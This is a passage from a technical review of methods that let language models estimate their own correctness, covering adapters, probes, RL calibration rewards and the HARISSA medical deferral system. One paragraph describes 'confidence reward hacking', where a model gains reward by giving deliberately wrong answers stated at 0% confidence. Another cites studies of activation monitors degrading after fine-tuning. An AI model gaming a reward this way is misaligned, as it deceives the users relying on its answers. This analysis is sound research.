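In two cases the researchers also dropped some wrong answers from the training set to prevent overfitting, which should distort the probabilities. The sizes they give for Mistral 7B on OpenbookQA imply that they kept about 1,000 of roughly 2,600 wrong answers, which multiplies the odds of a right answer in the training data by 2.5. A model that fitted this data perfectly would give a score of 0.71 to an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

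Chuang, Sarma and colleagues mainly wanted the score for routing, which means passing questions a small model is unsure about to a larger one. They measured how many questions Llama 3 8B had to pass to Llama 3 70B for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy. In most cases, the best alternative score was the probability of the answer after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Questions passed on, Self-REF | Questions passed on, fine-tuned answer probability |
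|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 90% |
| OpenbookQA | 49% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 70% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 80% |

With Mistral 7B as the small model, Self-REF had to pass between 50% and 75% of queries to the 70B model. It may need to pass on fewer queries partly because the small model's answers are better, not because its confidence estimates are, since the researchers fine-tuned the small model on each dataset but did not fine-tune the 70B model.

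The effect on task accuracy therefore matters, but there is little evidence about it. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues believe that the training does not degrade the model and even adds correct knowledge, but they give no table of accuracy before and after. The claim about knowledge is doubtful, since the base model had already produced every right answer in the training data. The adapters stay on during answering and the loss has no KL penalty, so the training can change the model's answers. They also did not test whether the model got worse at unrelated tasks.

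The calibration figures are also hard to use. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was low on the four datasets, between 1.9% and 9.0%, but the 1.9%, on GSM8K, comes with a Brier score of 0.400. A nearly calibrated estimator can't score much worse than 0.25, so at least one of these two numbers is wrong or uses an unusual definition.

Transfer was mixed. When the researchers trained on OpenbookQA and tested on MMLU, Mistral had to pass on 75% of the questions instead of 70%, and Llama 70% instead of 39%. They describe the loss as slight, which is fair for Mistral but not for Llama. Results were more encouraging when they deleted the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions. Self-REF was better than the other methods at giving low scores to the answers that had to be wrong, although it had not been trained on such questions.

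### An adapter that switches on after the answer

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, changes where in the text an adapter applies so that the adapter can reuse the results the base model has already stored for earlier tokens. In each attention layer, the model multiplies a token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' values. A token never attends to later ones, so its key and value stay the same however the text continues, and the model stores them in the key-value cache.

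An ordinary low-rank adapter can't use this cache, because it changes the matrices that produced the keys and values. Activated LoRA uses the adapted matrices only from position t onward, where a short invocation sequence begins. This is a fixed string of a few tokens that names the adapter's task. For a token at position i with hidden state xᵢ, the key is:

xᵢW if i < t, and xᵢ(W + Δ) if i ≥ t

Here W is the base model's key matrix and Δ is the adapter's low-rank correction. Queries and values follow the same rule.

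Greenewald and colleagues prove that the model's computations for tokens before position t are identical to the base model's. In the first layer, these tokens have the same inputs and weights as in the base model and attend only to one another, so their outputs are the same. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, where the same argument applies, and so on through the last layer. The adapter can therefore use the base model's cache unchanged. Several adapters can share one cache, for example to check the same answer for uncertainty and for unsupported claims.

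The computation saved grows with the length of the text. For a 10,000-token conversation and a four-token invocation sequence, the new tokens need about 40,000 comparisons with earlier ones in each attention head, while reprocessing the whole text needs on the order of 100 million. The practical gain is smaller because the adapter also has to write its output. Tests covered seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, with adapters that wrote 16 tokens each. On 250-token prompts, the adapter's step ran two to seven times faster than with ordinary LoRA. On the longest prompts, it ran more than 20 times faster for most models, and 35 times faster at best. The base model's own answer took as long as before, so the speedup for the whole process was lower.

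### From a probe to a written percentage

One of IBM's adapters reports how certain Granite 3.2 8B, an open model from the company, should be of its own answer. Greenewald and colleagues built it in two stages, with a probe as the teacher:

1. Granite answers questions from 20 datasets, and the researchers label each answer right or wrong.
2. They show Granite the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and save the last layer's hidden state at the one-token reply.
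3. A probe with three layers learns to predict the labels from these hidden states.
4. Temperature scaling adjusts the probe's probabilities.
5. The probe scores all the datasets, and the researchers round its probabilities to 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.
6. The adapter learns to write the rounded figure, as a digit from 0 to 9, after a four-token invocation sequence.

The probe averages over similar answers, so training on its output can give the model a target such as 70%, which is an advantage over training directly on labels of 0 or 1. The training data for P(IK) also had graded targets, but they came from repeated sampling, which takes much more computation.

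After temperature scaling, the probe had an ECE of 2% on test data. For the adapter, the researchers measured only how far its digit was from the probe's. The average difference was 0.49 steps, or about five percentage points, compared with 0.50 steps for an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data.

A companion paper, *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), tests the ordinary LoRA version against actual correctness. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, its ECE averaged 6.4% across subjects and never exceeded 10%. The base model's ECE averaged 20% and reached 60% on its worst subject. The activated version probably does about as well as the ordinary LoRA, since it follows the probe equally closely, but neither paper reports its ECE.

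Neither paper gives an AUROC for the adapter, so it is unknown how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model could reach a low ECE by stating roughly its average accuracy in each subject. Danilevsky and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy stayed at 89%, which is hard to believe for a model with 8 billion parameters, since Llama 3 70B scored 74% in the Self-REF experiments.

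The Granite adapter has several acknowledged limits. It tends toward middling scores because it extrapolates from questions it has seen to questions of very different difficulty. Its scores should be reliable across many realistic questions but may be strange on individual adversarial ones. It also applies only to Granite's answers. Users can ask for a score before Granite answers, but the adapter then bases the score on the question alone.

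The probe could arguably have done this job alone. It reads a frozen model that has just processed a short question after the answer, so it too can use the existing cache without altering the text. The adapter's main benefit is convenience, since a program gets a written number from standard software and doesn't need access to hidden states.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) places its adapter before the answer. It appends one special token that attends to the whole prompt, and a linear classifier turns the token's final hidden state into the probability that the model will answer correctly. It then leaves the token out of the cache, and the model starts writing from the last token of the original prompt.

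For each weight matrix W, the layer computes:

HW + (HΔW) ⊙ M

H contains the hidden states of all tokens, ΔW is the low-rank correction, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The mask M is 1 at the special token's position and 0 elsewhere, so the correction applies only to that token. The researchers adapt how the special token forms its query and how later steps in each layer process it. They don't adapt the key and value matrices, since the keys and values that matter come from the prompt.

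They trained and tested it on Qwen3-8B with two large sets of graded questions. One combined MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and the other was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. They mainly compared it with DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate and much smaller language model that read the prompt and predicted whether Qwen would answer correctly.

| Predictor of Qwen3-8B's success | AUROC, general questions | AUROC, HotpotQA |
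|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Classifier on the prompt's last token, frozen Qwen | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 |

A plain classifier using Qwen's own hidden states achieved most of the improvement over DeBERTa. The adapter added two points on the general questions and five on HotpotQA, where prompts are about five times as long. DeBERTa's limit on input length probably explains part of its disadvantage on HotpotQA. When Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues gave IntroLM only the first 512 tokens of each prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.778.

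Like P(IK), this score is based only on the question. It may not depend much on self-knowledge, because IntroLM on Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-1.7B's successes almost as well (AUROC 0.838) as Qwen3-1.7B predicted its own (0.842). The general questions also come from three benchmarks of different difficulty, so recognising the benchmark would help any predictor.

IntroLM is intended for routing, or deciding which questions to send to a larger model. An early score saves time here because the small model doesn't write an answer that the program will discard. At the same reliability as a DeBERTa router, IntroLM sent up to 50% fewer questions to a larger Qwen model and cut the total time by up to about a third. The reliability figure assumes that the larger model is always right, so it overstates the reliability of any router that uses that model often.

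Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same datasets, so their results don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar tasks. They acknowledge that programming, creative writing and long conversations may need further adaptation. They also don't report calibration. Their loss gives extra weight to the rarer class, as UHead's sometimes did. About 21% of the general questions were failures, so if the weights balanced the two classes exactly, a score of 0.5 would mean a 79% chance of success.

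### Why a mask protects the answers and a penalty only limits the change

Activated LoRA and IntroLM guarantee that the answer's next-token probabilities stay the same as the base model's, because attention runs one way and changing the weights at one position can't affect earlier positions. Activated LoRA changes the weights only after the answer has ended, and IntroLM changes them only at a token that the model never sees while writing. Every next-token probability in the answer therefore comes from the base weights and the base model's cache. The KL divergence from the base model is zero on every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data, apart from tiny rounding differences.

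A KL penalty can't do this, because it competes with the detection loss. Let d be the size of a small change to the weights that write the answer. Near the base model, KL divergence grows with the square of d, while the improvement in detection usually grows in proportion to d. With penalty strength κ and a detection benefit of b per unit of change, the part of the loss that depends on d is:

κd² − bd

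This is lowest at d = b / (2κ). A stronger penalty makes the change smaller, but the best d is zero only if changing the weights doesn't help detection. The penalty acts only on the training texts. Obeso and colleagues found that a strong penalty kept answer quality about the same, but this doesn't guarantee the same result for other prompts.

Self-REF's gradient masking offers neither kind of protection, because the training still changes weights that the model uses to write every answer.

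Even with a masked adapter, the score can affect later text if it stays in the conversation. Danilevsky and colleagues tell users who request a score before the answer to delete the score before Granite writes the answer.

The mask also limits what an adapter can change. When an ordinary adapter processes a finished answer, it can change the keys and values of every token, for instance to make signs of a doubtful date easier to find later. An activated adapter has to use the keys and values the base model stored, and can learn only better ways to find information in them. Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is why their adapters sometimes need a higher rank, though 32 was enough in their experiments. A detector that scores each token as the model writes, like that of Obeso and colleagues, couldn't adapt the hidden states it reads if it used such a mask.

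It is uncertain how much accuracy activated LoRA loses compared with ordinary LoRA. Across seven tasks and four models, ordinary LoRA was ahead by an average of 0.6 percentage points, well within noise, but individual results varied widely. On one Hindi writing task with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86% and the activated version 35%, while on classifying Bengali hate speech the activated version led by 85% to 70%. The near tie on the uncertainty adapter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the target came from a probe on the frozen model, so neither adapter had to find anything that the unmodified hidden states didn't already contain. A fairer test would train both versions directly on graded answers.

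Some evidence suggests that the base model stores the relevant information anyway. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the hidden state at the line break after an answer, before the model states its confidence. That hidden state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. An adapter that starts after the answer can read this kind of hidden state. But stated confidence is often wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also got much better results on free text when their adapter could reprocess the answer than when a probe read the frozen model.

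### Confidence written as text

A model can also learn to write the probability that its answer is correct in its reply, for example "Confidence: 80%". Users can read this number without special software, and the model can reason about its uncertainty before giving it. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible numbers after the word "Confidence". Most recent work instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

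*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answers fixed and applies a LoRA adapter only afterwards. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how widely their meanings were spread. Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers, converted this spread into a probability of error. The model then learned to write a brief reflection and a number close to that probability, with a reward of:

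1 − max(0.05, |stated uncertainty − target|)

An absolute difference works here only because the target is already a probability. If the target were the outcome, 0 or 1, the model would do best by exaggerating. For an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, stating 0 gives an expected difference of 0.30, while stating the true probability, 0.3, gives 0.42. The Brier score avoids this by squaring the difference.

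On trivia questions like those in training, Jenane and colleagues' model had an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model rewarded with the Brier score and 34.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned first. On GSM8K, which neither trained model had seen, the figures were 3.2%, 33.3% and 22.3%. Both trained models ranked answers about equally well there (AUROC 0.67), and only a little better than the untrained model (0.62). The experiments covered one model and one unfamiliar dataset, so the excellent calibration on GSM8K may not hold elsewhere. The training targets also come from sampling, which cannot detect mistakes the model makes consistently.

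Training the answer and the confidence together is more ambitious and riskier. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model gains by giving its best answer. With the Brier score alone, it could do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always remove this incentive. If the cross-entropy loss replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong one still scores about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward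 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on practical datasets. They also prove which rewards prevent it. If a right answer earns one point, the Brier score prevents it only when its weight is at most one.

Damani and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, with no KL penalty, and tested it there and on six other datasets.

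| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| The same, scored by a separate fine-tuned model | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

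The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all elsewhere. The model trained with it also ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better than a separate model trained on graded answers, but its replies were longer (249 tokens on average instead of 92). An ECE of 21% is still poor, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often high.

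In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the version with the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks also answered them less accurately than the untrained model. This version, which first imitated 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, had an ECE of 18%. Its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model and 50.9% for the version trained without the imitation step. The researchers suspect that the imitation step made the model forget some of its other abilities.

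Later work still tries to preserve accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the final answer, and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), confidence training made models from four families write consistently shorter reasoning, while their accuracy stayed close to that of the base models.

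## HARISSA, a fine-tuned model that decides when to defer

The routing experiments with Self-REF and IntroLM relied on a larger model to take over the hard questions. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own computers may have no such model, because sending records to a commercial service requires contracts, legal review and money. When its small local models fail, only a person can give a better answer. In this setting, *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses P(correct) to decide whether to use more computation on a question and whether to show the answer or defer, which means passing the question to a person.

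The experiments use two arrangements of Qwen 3.5, a newer generation of Alibaba's open models. In the "device" arrangement, a single model with 4 billion parameters (4B) can answer directly or reason at length first. Direct answers still contain some reasoning and average 565 tokens on MedQA (clinical questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), compared with 4,723 when the model reasons at length. In the "server" arrangement, the system can choose among 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B models, which all answer directly. The multiple-choice questions come from MedQA, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and 16 reasoning tasks from a collection called BBH.

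### Putting a price on errors, delays and deferrals

HARISSA tries to minimise a single cost:

cost = P(wrong answer shown) + λ × average seconds per question + μ × P(deferral)

Here λ is the penalty for each second and μ the penalty for each deferral, both measured in wrong answers. The formula follows *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) and *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025). Alkiek and colleagues treat one percentage point of accuracy as worth ten seconds on the device, so λ is 0.001, and half a second on the server, so λ is 0.02.

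The formula shows why a calibrated probability is more useful here than a score that only ranks answers. Showing an answer with probability q of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − q, and deferring it has a penalty of μ, so deferring is better whenever q is below 1 − μ. If a hospital considers a deferral one-fifth as bad as a wrong answer, it should defer every answer rated below 80%. HARISSA, however, reuses its threshold for trying a more resource-intensive way of answering, rather than deriving a deferral threshold from μ.

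### Training an adapter, then fitting new probes

Alkiek and colleagues had the model answer every training question in every available way, then used a program to grade the letters it chose. Each medical task had 10,178 training questions, and BBH had 2,188.

They then trained rank-16 adapters in the attention layers, along with temporary linear heads at two positions. At the last token of the prompt, one head for each way of answering predicts whether that way will succeed. At the last token of the answer, another head predicts whether the answer is right. Training with cross-entropy loss on both predictions changes the model's hidden states so that they separate successes from failures more clearly.

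After training, the researchers discarded the heads and fitted logistic regression probes to the tuned model's hidden states. The prefill probe uses the states at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, and the answer probe uses those at the last answer token. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate development questions, converts the probes' outputs into calibrated probabilities.

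A probe fitted before the tuning could fail because an adapter can move the information the probe relies on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data, then added rank-16 adapters to the models and left the probes unchanged. The median AUROC fell by 0.037, and 43% of cases lost at least 0.05. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage after moving probes for harmful requests from four base models to chat and reasoning models built on them. The probes' scores on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to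 35 degrees.

Unlike whether a request is harmful, whether a model's answer is right can change when the model changes. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimators on questions that a model answered correctly at one stage of its pretraining and wrongly at another. Adapters trained on earlier stages did worse on these questions than adapters trained on later stages, even when they did about equally well over all questions. HARISSA's tuning barely changes accuracy, so its probes probably need refitting mainly because the hidden states move.

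The refitted probes still have a weakness, because they learn from the same questions that the adapters were trained on for up to three passes. If the adapters memorised some of those labels, the hidden states will separate right from wrong answers more cleanly on the training questions than on new ones. Isotonic regression can correct the resulting overconfidence, but it can't improve the probes' ranking.

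### One question through the policy

HARISSA tries the available answering methods from cheapest to most expensive. It skips a method if the prefill probability is too low, and discards an answer if the answer probability is too low. The last method has no prefill check. If its answer probability is also too low, the question goes to a person.

The table follows one question on the server. The probabilities and thresholds (0.60 for skipping, 0.50 for both accepting and deferring) are invented, but the times are the measured averages for MedQA.

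| Model size | Probability before answering | Probability after answering | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.45 | | Skip | Almost none |
| 4B | 0.70 | 0.40 | Discard the answer | 9.8 s |
| 9B | 0.65 | 0.35 | Discard the answer | 20.5 s |
| 27B | Not checked | 0.45 | Defer to a person | 29.9 s |

The person receives the question after about 60 seconds. If the 9B model's answer had been rated 0.60, the policy would have shown it after 30 seconds, which is no faster than going straight to the 27B model. The method therefore saves time only if most questions stop early.

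### Nearly the accuracy of always reasoning

The device results compare HARISSA with answering every question the same way and with two earlier systems that decide when to reason. One, FrugalGPT, scores each direct answer with a separate small language model, and the other, Self-REF, uses the probability of its confidence token.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 82.2%, 5.7 s |
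| Always reason first | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s |
| FrugalGPT | 85.6%, 70.6 s | 63.9%, 8.7 s | 83.2%, 8.2 s |
| Self-REF | 84.5%, 45.0 s | 66.7%, 33.9 s | 85.7%, 12.2 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |

On MedQA, HARISSA reasoned on 29% of the questions and got almost all the accuracy gain of reasoning on every question. Choosing 29% at random would have given an accuracy of about 81%, so the answer probe was good at finding the questions where reasoning helped. The half-point difference from always reasoning is well within noise, since each score has a standard error of about one point.

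The prefill probe did not affect these results. Its skip threshold came out at zero on all three tasks, so the model always wrote a direct answer first. Removing the skip should therefore have changed nothing, but the paper's test without it gives different results, 86.6% in 39.7 seconds on MedQA and 67.5% in 26.5 seconds on MedMCQA. The difference may come from another training run or another threshold. In either case, small gaps between methods in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

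The time saved also depends on how much longer reasoning takes than a direct answer. With Google's Gemma 4, reasoning took only about 1.5 times as long on MedQA, and HARISSA saved little time. With Cogito, an 8B model, HARISSA reasoned on every MedQA question. All times are for an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, so a phone or laptop would probably be much slower.

### What the fine-tuning changed

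Alkiek and colleagues also fitted probes to the frozen model. They report that fine-tuning raised the answer probe's AUROC by 0.12 on MedQA, 0.06 on MedMCQA and 0.09 on BBH. Their detailed results come from a single run and don't quite match these figures. In those results, direct answers benefited most.

| Task | Direct answers, frozen | Direct answers, tuned | Reasoned answers, frozen | Reasoned answers, tuned |
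|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.716 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| BBH | 0.752 | 0.914 | 0.852 | 0.928 |

Perhaps an ordinary probe can already detect enough uncertainty after long reasoning that an adapter has less to add. The gain on direct answers is still more useful for saving time, because the probability of the direct answer determines whether the model reasons at all. Without fine-tuning, the policy was less accurate and slower than the tuned version, scoring 83.2% on MedQA in 36.5 seconds.

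The prefill probe improved by at most 0.05 on any task and stayed weak on medicine, at 0.61 to 0.66. A classifier given only the question text scored about 0.54 on MedQA but 0.71 to 0.81 on BBH. Evidently, the wording of a reasoning puzzle helps predict whether it is hard, while success on a medical question depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

Task accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points across all model sizes and both ways of answering. This is encouraging because the adapters stay on while the model writes and the training recipe has no KL penalty, a combination that clearly harmed the answers in Obeso and colleagues' tests. HARISSA's loss applies at only two token positions, which may harm answers less than scoring every token. But Alkiek and colleagues measured accuracy only on the kinds of question used for training, and exam scores can miss a decline in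 open-ended answers. A hospital would still need to check whether the tuned model can, for example, summarise a patient's record as well as before.

### Which questions reach a person

The next table shows HARISSA's results on the device when it was allowed to defer. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Questions deferred | Wrong answers shown, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers removed | Deferred questions the model had wrong |
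|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% → 9.7% | 32% | 53% |
| MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% → 17.4% | 45% | 59% |
| BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% → 7.4% | 35% | 93% |

On MedQA, deferring one question in eleven removed about a third of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as deferring at random. It withheld only about 5% of the correct answers, whereas withholding doubtful answers on the much harder SimpleQA removed about half or more of the correct ones. But more than one in ten of the remaining MedQA answers were wrong, which may be acceptable for a study aid but surely not for unsupervised medical advice.

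HARISSA takes longest on the questions it defers, because it uses the same threshold to accept an early answer and to show the final one. Any answer it accepts early has therefore already passed the deferral test. On the device, it can defer only after the model has answered directly and then reasoned, which takes about 91 seconds on MedQA. Zellinger and colleagues avoid this delay by giving each model in the sequence a second, lower threshold, below which the system defers immediately. The shared threshold is also why HARISSA deferred nothing on the two medical tasks on the server, although 18% of its MedQA answers and 40% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. It accepted every answer before reaching the 27B model, so no answer could fail the final test.

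The fault lies more in the policy than in the probabilities. When the researchers ranked all the answers and deferred the lowest 10%, the answer probe left fewer wrong answers than the model's own token probabilities or Self-REF's confidence in five of six comparisons. For BBH on the device, the probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of questions, compared with 7.6% for the best other method.

A hospital would probably also want a guaranteed limit on the error rate, which a threshold chosen on development questions doesn't provide. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies a standard confidence bound to 200 graded questions. For example, if 10 of 200 answers above a fixed threshold are wrong, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 8%. The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source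 as the 200.

### Choosing the size with the highest probability

On the server, HARISSA answered 81.8% of MedQA questions correctly in 11.6 seconds, about 12 points more than FrugalGPT or Self-REF in the same time. But both are weak baselines, since they used the 2B model's answer on 43% of questions. Always using the 4B model would have given 78.8% in 9.8 seconds. If one point of accuracy is worth half a second, as the paper assumes, always using the 4B model is slightly better than HARISSA on MedQA and clearly better on MedMCQA (63.1% in 7.8 seconds against 60.2% in 7.1), while HARISSA is better on BBH.

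Alkiek and colleagues also tried running all four model sizes and showing the answer with the highest probability. If the system always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave it, it would reach 95.3% on MedQA, although some of that would come from four models guessing among a few options.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use 27B | 88.4% | 74.7% | 93.3% |
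| Use the answer with the highest probability | 89.7% | 73.6% | 94.4% |
| Always pick a correct answer if there is one | 95.3% | 86.3% | 95.9% |

Picking the highest probability gained about one point on two tasks and lost about one on the third. It took more than twice as long (66 seconds instead of 30 on MedQA). Over all three test sets, it gained about 27 questions and lost about 23. As *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) describes, a router may fix many of the default model's failures but lose more questions that the default model had right.

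The probes were calibrated separately for each size, which isn't enough for a fair comparison between sizes. The choice of model matters only when the answers differ, and a probe can be well calibrated overall but not on those questions. Suppose the 4B model gives 1,000 answers rated 90%, and 900 are right, so its probe is perfectly calibrated at that rating. On 100 of these questions, the 27B model chooses a different option and rates it 80%. The 4B model might be right on only 35 of those 100, and the 27B model on 55. A system that picks the higher probability would still choose the 4B answer all 100 times and get 20 fewer right than if it had chosen the 27B answers.

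A good AUROC doesn't solve this either, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. An estimator can score well by recognising hard questions, but a hard question tends to lower the probability for every size, so recognising it doesn't help to choose among them. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, saw the same problem when several copies of a model discussed olympiad mathematics and the most confident one spoke next. Isotonic regression cut ECE from 27.8% to 0.8% but left AUROC at 0.72. A trained predictor raised AUROC to 0.81 but selected a correct answer 49.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the original confidence scores. Its most useful input was the round of discussion, which is the same for every candidate. The candidates were also usually all right or all wrong, so choosing well could gain little.

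Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule for choosing between two models compares their chances of being right, and uses the second when its chance is higher by more than the cost of running it. The rule requires each model's true chance on the question at hand, but HARISSA's probes only estimate these chances, and each does so for its own model without seeing the other models' answers.

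Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, are more optimistic about comparing calibrated confidences, and report that combining two similarly strong models can beat either alone. They group held-out questions by the first model's confidence and measure the second model's average advantage on the same questions in each group. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, estimate how likely the stronger model is to give a different answer, and subtract how often it disagrees with itself. When at most 40% of questions could go to the stronger model, this worked better than knowing the weaker model's exact chance of being right, because the stronger model may also fail on questions the weaker one gets wrong. A probe trained on which of two differing answers was correct might do even better. Alkiek and colleagues conclude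 that beating the 27B model requires a probe that compares model sizes.

### Exam questions from a familiar source

Every HARISSA result comes from multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answer by its letter and the last token comes just after the model has chosen an option. A clinician's question usually has no list of options, and the answer may be partly right. For each test, Alkiek and colleagues also trained and calibrated on questions from the same dataset. They didn't try the MedQA probes on MedMCQA, which would have been an easy first test of transfer between two sets of medical questions.

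There is reason to expect HARISSA's answer probe to predict errors less well in subjects it wasn't trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions like those in training, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model chose the same option, which can't reveal an error the model makes every time. HARISSA's probe has more information because it reads a finished answer, so its predictions may worsen less.

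## Independent tests of transfer and of self-knowledge

Most results so far come from the researchers who built the systems, who usually also chose and trained the methods they compared them against. Independent tests are fewer and generally less favourable.

### Calibration tuning on Phi-4

*Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of Nous Research, a developer of open models, describes an attempt to apply calibration tuning to Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers sampled three answers to each question and graded every answer with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer; a language model acting as judge; and AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree on the facts. They kept only answers on which all three graders agreed. They trained a low-rank adapter to reply A or B when asked whether the previous answer was correct, using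 about 20,000 examples from a mix of datasets that excluded the test set. As Kapoor and colleagues recommend, they turned the adapter on only while the model scored an answer.

The method worked, but the post describes it as "not substantially better than baselines" so far. The post plots the scores without giving the numbers, covers one model, and calls the results preliminary. A small but real improvement would also fit that description, so this is weak evidence against calibration tuning.

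One possible reason for the disappointing result is that training has less to improve in a stronger model. On MMLU, Xiao and colleagues compared asking a model whether its answer was right with an estimator trained on that model's graded answers. Training raised AUROC from 0.643 to 0.853 for Phi-3-mini, an older and smaller relative of Phi-4, but only from 0.861 to 0.876 for Qwen3-32B. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3-70B scored only 0.584 when asked about its own answers, while a trained estimator reached 0.849.

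The held-out test set is a less convincing reason, because Kapoor and colleagues also tested on MMLU, which their training mix left out. But that mix contained many similar exam questions, so the Nous test may have been a bigger change from the training data.

The training recipe could matter too. Discarding every answer on which the graders disagreed leaves mostly clear-cut cases, which may teach an adapter little about borderline ones. The post also mentions no KL penalty in training. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the penalty nearly tripled ECE but hardly changed AUROC, so its absence could explain poor calibration but not poor ranking.

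A second outside comparison also found only a modest benefit. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) includes a baseline labelled "CT", apparently calibration tuning, on multiple-choice MMLU-Pro questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. CT had an AUROC of 0.573 and an ECE of 21.5%, compared with 0.498 and 25.3% for P(True) and 0.679 and 4.5% for the paper's own method. But the baselines look suspiciously weak, perhaps because the researchers did not train them well. Three versions of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had AUROCs of almost exactly 0.50, no better than guessing, while a simple final-token probe in the Gnosis experiments reached 0.69 on the same benchmark with a smaller model.

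### Two thousand probes on unfamiliar data

Adapters were supposed to improve on frozen probes, which transfer poorly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets. The probes predicted errors best from the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with Mistral 7B Instruct, reading the answer token instead of the last token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. But the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than scores computed from the model's token probabilities, which need no training.

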